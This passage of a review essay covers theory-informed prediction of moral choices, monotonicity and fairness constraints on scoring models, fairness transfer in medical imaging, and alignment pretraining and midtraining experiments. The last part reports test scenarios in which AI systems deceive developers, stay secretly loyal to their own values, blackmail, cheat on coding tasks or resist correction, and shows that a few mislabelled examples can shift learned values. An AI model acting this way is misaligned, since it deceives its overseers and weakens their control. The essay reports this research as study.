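A flexible model can also incorporate a theory. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), the final version of the competition study, concludes that theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful and the theory alone predicts poorly. Plonsky and colleagues report that their model, which combines theory with machine learning, outperformed deep learning on large datasets.

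*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) found the opposite when the lotteries were described in words instead of numbers, for instance by saying that an option suits risk-takers. Models without psychological theory then predicted people's choices better than models that used BEAST. BEAST calculates with payoffs and probabilities, which such descriptions leave vague. People usually encounter moral cases in words too, so a theory that works on lists of characters may lose its advantage on ordinary accounts of what someone did.

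*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) found little difference between theory-based and standard methods on a small moral dataset. The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 55 people, who had chosen which of two patients should receive a kidney. Their model transforms each fact about a patient, for example by treating any number of dependants as equivalent, then adds up the results.

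| Model | First group (15 people) | Second group (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-built model | 90% | 90% |
| Logistic regression (a simple weighted sum) | 90% | 89% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% |

The flexible models did slightly worse, but a plain weighted sum achieved nearly all the gain. The theory-built model was more useful for explaining decisions. It showed that one participant cared whether a patient had any dependants but much less about how many, a pattern logistic regression missed.

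Language models can answer moral dilemmas without training on Moral Machine decisions. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares them with people. For each of nine factors, such as age or species, it calculates how much a change in that factor alters the chance that a character survives. It then measures the distance between the model's nine results and those of visitors to the Moral Machine website.

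The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models come close to people's average preferences on these dilemmas but exaggerate them (Takemoto, 2024), and that models' judgements match people's well in some languages and badly in others (Jin and colleagues, 2025). Exaggeration doesn't make a model less accurate at predicting individual answers. If 75% of people would spare a child over an old man, a model that always spares the child predicts those answers as well as possible, but its predictions leave out the quarter of people who disagree. As a prior, it would be centred roughly correctly but far too confident. These comparisons also don't show how many human judgements a language model saves, since its training text already contains an unknown number of them.

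### Other people and other dilemmas

Most of these tests used new examples of the same kind of dilemma. Kim and colleagues suggested applying the weights learned from driving dilemmas to other moral problems, but did not try it. Sivill applied their method to 20 varied dilemmas, on subjects from coma patients to bear attacks, and had to devise new features and fit new weights. Accuracy rose as Sivill added features, up to seven, and then fell, and the fitting procedure failed with eleven. The general form of the model carried over, but Sivill did not test whether what is learned about a person's values in one setting holds in another.

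The same dilemmas can produce different results with different people. Agrawal and colleagues noticed that Moral Machine visitors gave criminals less protection than other humans, and confirmed this in a preregistered experiment with paid volunteers. Participants saved criminals over dogs between 9 and 24 percentage points less often than they saved other people over dogs. But the overall rates were very different in the two groups. When a criminal was crossing illegally in front of the car, 37% of the website's visitors saved him over the dog, compared with 63% of the volunteers. A model fitted to the website's data would have correctly predicted that criminals get less protection, but not what most of the volunteers chose in this case.

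Accurate prediction also doesn't make the judgements right. Adding a separate rule for criminals helped the choice model predict respondents' choices, but doesn't settle whether a criminal's life should count for less. The same applies to the weights for sex, fitness and social status. A designer who wants a car to ignore these features would have to remove them from the model, which would then predict the respondents' choices less well. Sivill proposes using the inferred weights to check whether a population, or a piece of software, is biased by characteristics such as age or race, which doesn't require treating people's judgements as correct.

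## Moral rules imposed on models that score people

A designer can stop a model from using a feature such as sex or social status by removing it, but often wants to keep a feature and limit how it affects the model's output. For example, a college may want its admissions model to use grades but never lower an applicant's score because of a better grade. Researchers can use rules like this to test the bias–variance trade-off directly, by training the same model with and without the rule and comparing the results.

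### A better grade never lowers your score

Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, express such rules as monotonicity constraints. Let z be the feature in question and x everything else the model knows about a person. The score f satisfies the constraint if

f(x, z + t) ≥ f(x, z)

for every x, every z and every increase t > 0. Raising z while everything else stays the same can raise the score or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. This is a hard constraint.

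Wang and Gupta use the constraint to impose two moral principles: that a model should not penalise people for good attributes, and that it should favour the less fortunate when all else is equal. Many everyday norms have the same form. For example, a longer parking offence should not bring a smaller fine, and a babysitter should not earn less for working more hours.

Their main example predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam from only their undergraduate grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school admission test. The dataset has 27,234 students, with 19,064 used for training. Even with this much data and only two inputs, a neural network predicted that students with an LSAT score of 15 were more likely to pass with a grade average of 2.7 than with one of 3.5. For students with a grade average of 2.5, it predicted a higher chance of passing with an LSAT score of 10 than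 with one of 15.

Two other kinds of model made similar mistakes: gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and a generalised additive model, which fits a flexible curve to each input and adds the curves together. The models probably fitted chance patterns in the sample where combinations of grades and test scores were rare. Wang and Gupta then retrained the additive model with one constraint on grades and one on LSAT scores.

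| Model | Constraints | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0 | 94.93% | 94.89% |
| Additive model | 2 | 94.90% | 94.97% |
| Neural network | 0 | 94.97% | 94.89% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0 | 95.04% | 94.80% |

The constraints slightly lowered accuracy on the training data and slightly raised it on the test data, which is consistent with reduced overfitting. But the test set had about 5,400 students, so the improvement was only about four more correct predictions. That is too few to show that the rule helped, though the experiment does show that it did not measurably reduce test accuracy. Test accuracy also depends mostly on common kinds of student, so it is a poor measure of how the rule affects the unusual students it protects.

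The constraint holds for every possible applicant, so it will still hold if a different population starts to apply. However, the model's predictions for the new applicants may be wrong.

### What the rule costs

Wang and Gupta also studied 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. Only 122 customers in the training data were three or more months behind with a payment, and a model without constraints rated people five or six months behind as safer than people two or three months behind. Requiring that paying earlier never count against a customer removed this reversal. In a model with two inputs, the constraint raised test accuracy from 81.55% to 81.60%, but in a model with 24 inputs, six constraints lowered it from 82.02% to 80.86%.

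Wang and Gupta attribute this fall to chance because training accuracy barely changed. But the fall amounts to about 70 extra mistakes among 6,000 test customers. If both models were tested on the same customers, chance would be a likely explanation only if their predictions differed for more than a thousand customers.

A later benchmark also suggests that monotonicity constraints slightly reduce predictive performance. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared gradient-boosted trees with and without the constraints on five credit datasets, including the Taiwanese one. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses. On the Taiwanese data, the constraints lowered AUC by 0.8% to 1.2%, and the confidence intervals for all three software libraries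 excluded zero.

Koklev also trained models with every constraint reversed, so that missing payments, for example, could only make a customer look safer. This is the same kind of control as Adly's wrong symmetry. The table gives the results for this test, which used the XGBoost library.

| Dataset | Training records | Features constrained | AUC lost, right direction | AUC lost, wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
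| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% (not significant) | 2.5% (not significant) |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |

On average, the reversed constraints reduced AUC by 8.6%, compared with 0.9% for the correct ones. The two largest losses were on the two largest datasets, because more data can't correct a hard constraint. The correct constraints barely reduced AUC on the same datasets. In the Lending Club test, models trained on loans made up to 2015 ranked loans from 2017 and 2018, so the correct constraints also did little harm on data from later years.

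The constraints did the most harm on the Polish data, where they raised the squared error of the predicted probabilities by about 13%. This result is harder to explain, because correct constraints should help most when data are scarce. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints left the model too little flexibility for a sample of that size. Some of the constraints may also have been false. Reversing the constraints made the loss only 1.6 times as large, which suggests that their direction was less informative than in the other datasets. The study doesn't vary the number of training records within a dataset, so it can't show whether a correct constraint saves data.

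Many of these credit rules are fair and roughly true, because people who miss payments default more often. A rule that favours the less fortunate, though, may not match the data. Wang and Gupta tested one on 619,327 requests for school funding from the website DonorsChoose. Their model predicted which requests the site would class as "exciting", and the constraints stopped it from ranking a request lower because the school was poorer or the project would reach more students.

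When the model used only these two features, its test AUC was 0.517 without the constraints and 0.518 with them. When it used all 28, the AUC was 0.746 either way. But an AUC of 0.517 is barely better than guessing. The two features contained little information about the outcome, so limiting their use could do little harm. A harder test would apply a moral rule that contradicts a strong pattern in the data.

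### From individuals to groups

A rule about individuals does not guarantee a fair result for groups. Suppose a college's model scores applicants out of 100 and gives poorer applicants 5 points more than richer ones with the same record. Applicants with many extracurricular activities get 80 if they are richer and 85 if they are poorer, while those with few get 30 if they are richer and 35 if they are poorer. If 60% of richer applicants but only 20% of poorer ones have many activities, the richer group averages 60 and the poorer group 45, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

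Wang and Gupta prove a limit on how large the reversal can be. For scores that are never negative,

average score of richer group ≤ C × average score of poorer group,

where C is the largest ratio between how common a record is in the richer group and how common it is in the poorer one. In the example, C is 60%/20% = 3, so the richer group's average could be as high as 135, which is no limit at all on a scale of 100. The bound is useful only when the groups have similar records.

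They also prove that replacing a model with the nearest one that obeys the rule cannot increase the average gap between groups, although with more than two groups, the gap between some pairs can still grow. But a model can give two groups equal averages and still treat individuals in ways that break the rule badly.

In the funding experiment, the constraints reduced the largest gap in acceptance rates favouring richer schools from 0.70 to 0.02 percentage points with two features, and from 0.75 to 0.26 with 28 features. Both gaps were already small without the constraints. The improvement was probably weaker with 28 features because the other features also differ between rich and poor schools, and the constraints don't limit how the model uses them.

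### When the labels are biased

These comparisons treat the labels in the test data as correct. Wang and Gupta give a hypothetical case in which the labels are biased. Recruiters who discriminate by age score a set of CVs, and a model trained on those scores learns to mark down people with many years of experience. A monotonicity constraint prevents this. But if the same recruiters also scored the test CVs, the constraint will appear to make the model less accurate.

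Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can increase true accuracy when the training data are biased. The constraint, equal opportunity, requires a model to accept the same share of each group's positive cases.

Suppose a firm trains a model on assessments of 8,000 past job applicants, 6,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. Half of each group are qualified on paper. Of these, 90% are really suitable for the job, compared with 10% of the rest. The best possible rule is therefore to accept everyone qualified on paper, which misclassifies 10% of people. The assessors judged group A correctly, but they marked half of the suitable applicants in group B as unsuitable.

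As a result, only 45% of B's qualified applicants have a positive label. A model trained purely for accuracy will reject them, because rejection matches the label 55% of the time.

| Rule | Mistakes according to the assessors | Mistakes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Accept qualified applicants from both groups | 1,200 | 800 |
| Accept qualified applicants from A, reject all of B | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| Reject everyone | 3,500 | 4,000 |

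Equal opportunity rules out the second option, which accepts 90% of the positive cases in A and none in B. Under this constraint, the model could reject all of B only by also rejecting all of A, which would cause far more mistakes. The first option satisfies the constraint even on the biased labels, because the assessors' errors removed half of B's positive labels among qualified and unqualified applicants alike, so 90% of the remaining positive labels still belong to qualified people. The constrained model therefore chooses the first option, which is the best rule.

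The constraint lowers accuracy from 86.25% to 85% when measured against the assessors' labels, but raises it from 80% to 90% when measured against applicants' actual suitability. Testing the model on applicants held back from training would not reveal this, because their labels contain the same bias. The firm would need better evidence of suitability, such as how people performed after it hired them. An apparent loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence against a fairness constraint when the labels may be biased.

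### When the constraint finds the best rule

Let r be group B's share of the data, η the share of people whose true outcome differs from what the best rule predicts, and ν the share of B's positive labels that are lost. The first condition in Blum and Stangl's theorem, simplified to leave out missing records, is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

The formula counts positive labels minus negative ones among qualified applicants. In the example, group A has a surplus of 2,400 positive labels and group B a deficit of 100, so the total is well above zero and accepting qualified applicants is better than rejecting everyone. A second condition makes the same comparison among unqualified applicants and ensures that the best rule is better than accepting everyone. If B makes up at most a quarter of the data and η is below a third, training with the constraint finds the best rule as long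 as any of B's positive labels remain.

The constraint makes no difference when the bias is mild. With η = 10%, a model trained only for accuracy also finds the best rule until about 44% of B's positive labels are lost. Past that point, most of B's qualified applicants look unsuitable.

Similar fairness rules can fail on the same data. Equalised odds also requires the model to wrongly accept the same share of each group's negative cases. In the example, it would forbid the best rule, which accepts 10% of A's negative cases but appears to accept 37% of B's because many of B's negative labels are false. Demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates, would work here, since changing labels doesn't change who applied. But Blum and Stangl show that if half of B's positive cases were missing from the data, demographic parity could forbid the best rule even with no noise.

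The firm could also correct the data and leave the model unconstrained. Counting each positive label in group B three times would make B's share of positives equal to A's, and a model trained for accuracy would then find the best rule. This correction fails if some of B's negative cases are also missing, so that B's share of positives looks normal. The firm then couldn't tell from the overall figures that the data needed correcting.

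This all depends on the two groups being equally qualified. If only 20% of group B were qualified, the best rule would accept 90% of A's positive cases but 69% of B's, even with perfect labels, which would violate equal opportunity. In Sterkenburg's terms, the constraint works here as an assumption about the world. Blum and Stangl accept that equal rates are not always realistic, but they cite crimes for which groups have very different arrest rates despite offending at similar rates. They also assume unlimited data, so they show that the constraint can remove statistical bias, but not that it reduces the number of examples a learner needs.

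Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They extend the result in three ways:

- The noise may vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed limit.
- With any distribution of data, the constraint still recovers the best decisions on clear cases if the ideal model may pass uncertain ones to a human.
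- The model may come from any family, provided that the best member of the family is fair and remains the best after small changes to the data.

The result still requires the ideal model to be fair in each case, so it doesn't cover groups for which the most accurate decisions are unequal. Sharma and Deshpande also study bias that builds up over several rounds, as when each year's decisions affect the next year's data. They derive a limit on the number of rounds before the constraint stops recovering the best rule.

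A more recent approach, *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), has the designer describe how the data became biased, then trains a model to make few errors on unbiased data. This replaces a general fairness rule with a specific factual assumption, which people can check against what they know of the assessors.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found in experiments that changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative made models much less fair than including fewer people from the group did. Leaving the group out of the training data altogether could produce a fairer model, even when only a few labels were wrong. This can work when a rule learned from one group also suits the other, which is again an assumption about the groups.

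### Fairness at hospitals the model has not seen

A monotonicity constraint limits the model's response to every possible input, whereas equal opportunity constrains averages over a particular population. A model that satisfies equal opportunity on one population may therefore not satisfy it on another.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, then tested them on other X-rays from Boston and on five datasets from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the United States. For most tasks, they measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of missed disease. Standard models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several training methods closed such gaps on the Boston data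 with little loss of overall accuracy, though they sometimes made the predicted probabilities less reliable for one group than for another.

Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness transferred less reliably. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient characteristic. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more. Models with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy in Boston often did not have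 the best trade-off at other hospitals.

Moving a model to data from another place can open a gap between two groups by affecting one more than the other. One model, trained on X-rays from California to recognise healthy patients, worked almost equally well for men and women there. On the Boston data, the share of ill patients it wrongly classified as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

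Yang and colleagues measured how accurately they could predict a patient's age, sex or race from a model's internal features. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and characteristic, the models whose features least accurately predicted these characteristics were fairer at new hospitals, on average, than the models with the smallest fairness gap at the hospitals where they were trained. The training method that worked best also removed information about these characteristics from the features.

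One likely reason is that a model can use group membership as a shortcut, for instance by treating old age as a sign of disease, and the shortcut may not work at another hospital. But removing the information also relies on an assumption, which can be wrong. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, for example, so a model that can't detect sex may make worse predictions.

### Finding out what changed

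A fairness correction can also leave a larger gap between groups than no correction would. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model on patients in a hospital's general intensive care units to predict who would stay more than three days, then tested it on patients in the hospital's cardiac ones. Without a correction, accuracy differed between age groups by up to about 7 percentage points in both types of unit. Adjusting the predictions to satisfy equalised odds reduced the gap to 0.8 points in the general units but increased it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

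The original gaps were the same size but had different patterns. Patients aged 45 to 64 did worse than others in the general units and better than others in the cardiac units. A correction that helped them in the general units may therefore have added to their existing advantage in the cardiac units.

Schrouff and colleagues propose a way to find out what has changed between two places:

1. Draw a diagram of what causes what. In their skin disease example, age and sex affect which condition a person has, and all three affect the photograph.
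2. Take one variable at a time and reweight the data so that its causes have the same distribution in both places.
3. Test whether the variable still differs. If it does, the change of place affects that variable directly.

They applied the tests to a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. It had been trained on 12,024 cases from the United States, where its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the difference was 12.86 points. The Colombian cases differed from the American ones in every respect tested. The patients were older, three conditions differed in frequency even among patients of the same age and sex, and photographs of the same condition also differed.

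Each fairness measure transfers only under particular kinds of shift. Equal acceptance rates carry over if each group has the same mix of features in both places. Equalised odds carries over if the mix is the same among people who share both a group and an outcome. Neither condition held for the skin model, so no correction made in the United States could be relied on in Colombia. The tests require some data from the new place and may miss a real change if the sample is small. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data early from the places where a system will be used.

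Where such data are scarce, a designer can try to create more varied examples. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) used an image generator to add synthetic pictures of under-represented conditions and groups to the training data. This changes what the model learns about each group without imposing a rule on its results.

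These methods help only if someone checks the results for each group. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a review of systems that combine several kinds of medical data, found that most studies report only overall performance. Overall AUC can be high even when a model misses disease much more often in one group. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* explains that AUC summarises performance over every possible cut-off between healthy and ill, whereas a clinic uses one cut-off to decide which patients get a follow-up.

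## Language models pretrained on descriptions of good conduct

A monotonicity constraint is practical because a scoring model has a single output and a known list of inputs. A language model can produce any text, so nobody can write such a constraint for everything it might do. Its developers can instead add descriptions of good conduct to the text it learns from. These descriptions act as a soft constraint, which later training may strengthen, leave unchanged or override.

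### What a base model expects of an AI assistant

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Midtraining continues the same task on a smaller, more carefully chosen set. The result is a base model, which can continue any document but doesn't reliably behave as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and often reinforcement learning.

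A base model can already play the part of an assistant. Given a text that begins "You are an AI assistant" and describes a dilemma, it writes a continuation that its training makes likely. The assistant may behave badly in that continuation, because web text includes novels about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad conduct that a base model draws on when playing an assistant. Aligned conduct here means respecting the intentions of developers and the interests of people, while misaligned conduct includes deceiving them, seeking power and resisting correction.

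If post-training only partly replaces the prior learned in pretraining, warnings about misaligned AI in the pretraining data could help make models misaligned. To test this, Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch and varied only the text about AI.

### Four versions of the training data

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion in midtraining. There were four versions of the data:

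- Unfiltered data contained the usual amount of text about AI.
- Filtered data lacked most text about AI. A list of blocked terms removed about 9% of the pretraining data.
- A third version added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly to the unfiltered data.
- A fourth version added synthetic documents in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well.

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens. Other language models wrote them, in forms such as news articles, research papers and film summaries.

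The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. Each question in the first group had about 2,800 matching documents of each kind. The textbook questions had none, so they test whether the effect carries over to other scenarios.

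All four models then received identical post-training. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. In the last two columns, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
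| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| With misaligned examples | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| With aligned examples | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to questions with no matching documents. The effect of the misaligned examples is harder to explain. They raised the base model's rate by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the others, and after post-training, the model trained on them did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of bad conduct may represent such conduct more clearly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress.

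### Adding the documents late

This result changed with when the models were given the synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues also trained models that were given them only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage of one billion tokens after it. These models were given about a tenth as much synthetic text. The table shows their misaligned choices on the article questions after post-training, with the same prompt as before.

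| When the documents were added | Aligned examples | Misaligned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 34% | 34% |
| Throughout training | 9% | 21% |
| Midtraining only | 14% | 42% |
| Extra stage only | 9% | 43% |

Adding the aligned examples only in the last tenth of training therefore gave most of their benefit. Without the reminder to be helpful, honest and harmless, however, adding them in midtraining achieved only about half the improvement that adding them throughout did.

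Misaligned examples added late in training did lasting harm. Before post-training, they raised the rate on the textbook questions from 40% to 60% when added in midtraining and to 68% when added in the extra stage, so this bad prior generalised. Nobody has explained why the same kind of document helped when spread through training but did harm when concentrated at the end.

Adding the aligned examples slightly lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability, from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training and to 47% when they appeared late in training. The model with misaligned examples throughout averaged 46%, so the drop may come from adding synthetic text of any kind. Chance may also explain part of it, since Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each model only once.

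### What the two-option questions measure

A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% may reflect near-random guessing rather than a learned association between AIs and misbehaviour. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position over the other, which is consistent with guessing. If it was guessing, the aligned documents mostly supplied a prior rather than correcting a bad one.

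The right answers are also obvious to a capable model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The questions measure which option a model associates with its role, not what it would do during a long task with real tools, which models of this size can't carry out.

More capable models may need the documents less. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models with about 7 billion parameters, were much more capable than Tice and colleagues' models, averaging 64% and 66% respectively on the general tests. With the same prompt, they chose the misaligned option on 8% and 13% of the article questions.

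The documents also closely resembled the test. Tice and colleagues also tried adding a kind and dependable AI companion to classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*. These stories were far less effective, perhaps because little of their text concerned AI or high-stakes decisions. Anthropic later had more success with stories and documents about its constitution.

### Do the documents save post-training data?

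Because the main experiment compares models after a fixed amount of post-training, it shows that the aligned documents improved the outcome, but not how many post-training examples they replaced. To find that number, researchers would have to post-train the unfiltered model on increasing amounts of data and see when, if ever, its rate fell to 9%. Bourgin and colleagues varied the amount of data in this way in a study of gambling choices.

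The comparison is also uneven because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, whereas the test was about deception, power and loss of control. A fairer comparison would have included the test's scenarios in the post-training conversations. The total amount of data did not fall either, since the model with aligned examples throughout saw about 5.5 billion tokens of them, compared with about 4 billion in the conversations used for post-training. Any saving comes from replacing expensive data with cheap synthetic text. Generating a billion tokens of it cost about $500.

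Two experiments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) come closer to measuring how much data a value-laden prior saves. The researchers inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. Each comment applied a written constitution to the text before it. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters, then post-trained them on 300,000 conversations whose answers expressed the constitution's values.

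One experiment varied the share of conversations about safety from 0% to 60%. Models trained on the comments throughout pretraining followed the constitution best at every setting, and chose the fewest risky options in unfamiliar dilemmas. Adding safety conversations barely changed either result, so within this range they could not replace the pretraining comments. However, the other conversations also expressed the constitution's values, so even the 0% setting included some moral instruction.

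The other experiment removed from post-training every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. Models with the early comments still cited the missing articles at 21% of the normal rate, while models without them never did. This shows that an assistant can display something learned in pretraining without matching post-training examples. But an article number is an arbitrary label that the second group had no way to learn, so the gap is little evidence of how many examples it would take to teach the conduct itself.

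### Whether values must come first

The late-stage models in *Alignment Pretraining* suggest that its results came more from the content of the documents than from their early position. Minder and colleagues found the opposite for unfamiliar moral dilemmas. A model that received the same comments only at the end of pretraining did no better than a model without them. Starting early added about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion.

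The difference may depend on how closely the training text resembled the test. Tice and colleagues' documents described an AI facing the same kinds of choice as in the test, whereas Minder and colleagues' comments responded to ordinary web pages, and nothing in training targeted the test dilemmas. Text introduced late in training may be enough to teach a model about the type of situation it describes, while a more general disposition may need exposure in many contexts. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of text both early and late in training.

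The best time to introduce such material also depends on the conduct in question. Minder and colleagues found that late comments worked at least as well as early ones for helping a model resist prompts designed to get round its refusals. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text at different points in training. With ordinary methods of generating answers, the models that complied least with harmful requests were often those first trained on this material 20% to 60% of the way through training.

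Teaching a model about good conduct early in training doesn't remove the need for suitable post-training. Minder and colleagues' models improved on moral dilemmas only when the post-training answers matched the character that the comments had established.

### A larger model and more realistic tasks

Sceptics think post-training matters far more than anything a model learned beforehand. The AI Futures Project points out in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be, not like the robots of science fiction.

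OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a larger test from March 2026, gives this view some support. Researchers trained one model about the size of o4-mini on some 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, and another on a similar amount of their misaligned documents. A third model was not trained on either set. All three then had extensive reasoning training, but no safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

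On the two-option questions, the models stayed in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. That order did not hold on tests less like the documents. In conversation, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third model. The model trained on aligned documents did better in a scenario where it has an incentive to blackmail someone, but the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, such as coding problems that it can pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

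If descriptions of bad conduct help as much as descriptions of good conduct, the documents can't be working only as a prior about how an AI behaves. OpenAI suggests that the documents make alignment more salient, so later training can shape the relevant conduct more easily. This explanation would also fit the surprisingly good post-trained model in the original study.

OpenAI tested only one set of documents and added it late, so the experiment does not show whether values present from the start of pretraining would survive. Geodesic Research, which ran the original study, has since focused mainly on whether alignment priors survive long reinforcement learning.

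### When later training contradicts the prior

In the original study, the effect of the aligned documents persisted through another 730 million tokens of unrelated training on Python and multiple-choice questions. But it gave no protection against harmful data. After fine-tuning on dangerous medical, financial or sports advice, all four models became misaligned well beyond those subjects.

Midtraining has the most influence when later examples are ambiguous. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning, depending on which documents they were trained on first. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) examined how firm such values are in models with up to 110 billion parameters.

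Their main experiment is set in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. One model was midtrained on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares work out fairly, and another on the same amount about clerks who pick the cheapest crew. Both models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. On new cases where the two differed, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

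The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases that favoured the other motive. The charter model's rate fell to 13% and the profit model's to 46%.

This is roughly how a soft constraint should behave. The ambiguous examples fit both motives, so only the prior favours one over the other. The 164 replacements are the only examples that distinguish the motives, and they all support the same one. A developer could easily miss a few mistaken examples among thousands, and talking to the model may not reveal them. The altered charter model still recited the charter and endorsed it about as often as the unaltered one.

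Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that the later examples never demonstrate. They fine-tuned models on examples covering five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on the full charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. The documents therefore replaced some demonstrations, but they helped less when they described these two clauses without showing clerks applying them.

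Results at one model size may not hold at another. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used midtraining to confine bad conduct to a specially marked context. The benefit at 120 billion parameters did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion or 550 billion.

### Concern for animals

Most people agree that an AI should not deceive its developers, but they disagree about how much weight it should give to animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied concern for animals in *Alignment midtraining for animals* partly because ordinary post-training barely covers it, which makes the effect of new documents easier to see.

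Researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 3,000 documents that link AI systems with compassion for animals. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on unrelated conversations and tested them with 26 questions about animal welfare.

| Unrelated conversations | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
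|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but it had effectively disappeared after 5,000 conversations. The documents also contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the first row doesn't show that they teach values more efficiently. The advantage disappeared partly because the other model improved. Unrelated conversations can raise the score by making a model better at answering questions in general.

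Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the values faded in their study, unlike in Tice and colleagues' study, because they added the documents to a model that had already been post-trained. The amount of text may also matter, since Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million tokens of synthetic documents and Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million.

The animal-welfare model also showed more compassion towards people than a model trained on documents about urban density did, even though the animal-welfare documents never mentioned people. This difference remained significant after unrelated training. Whether it is good for a value to spread this way depends on the value, because a contested one could also affect answers on subjects where nobody meant to apply it.

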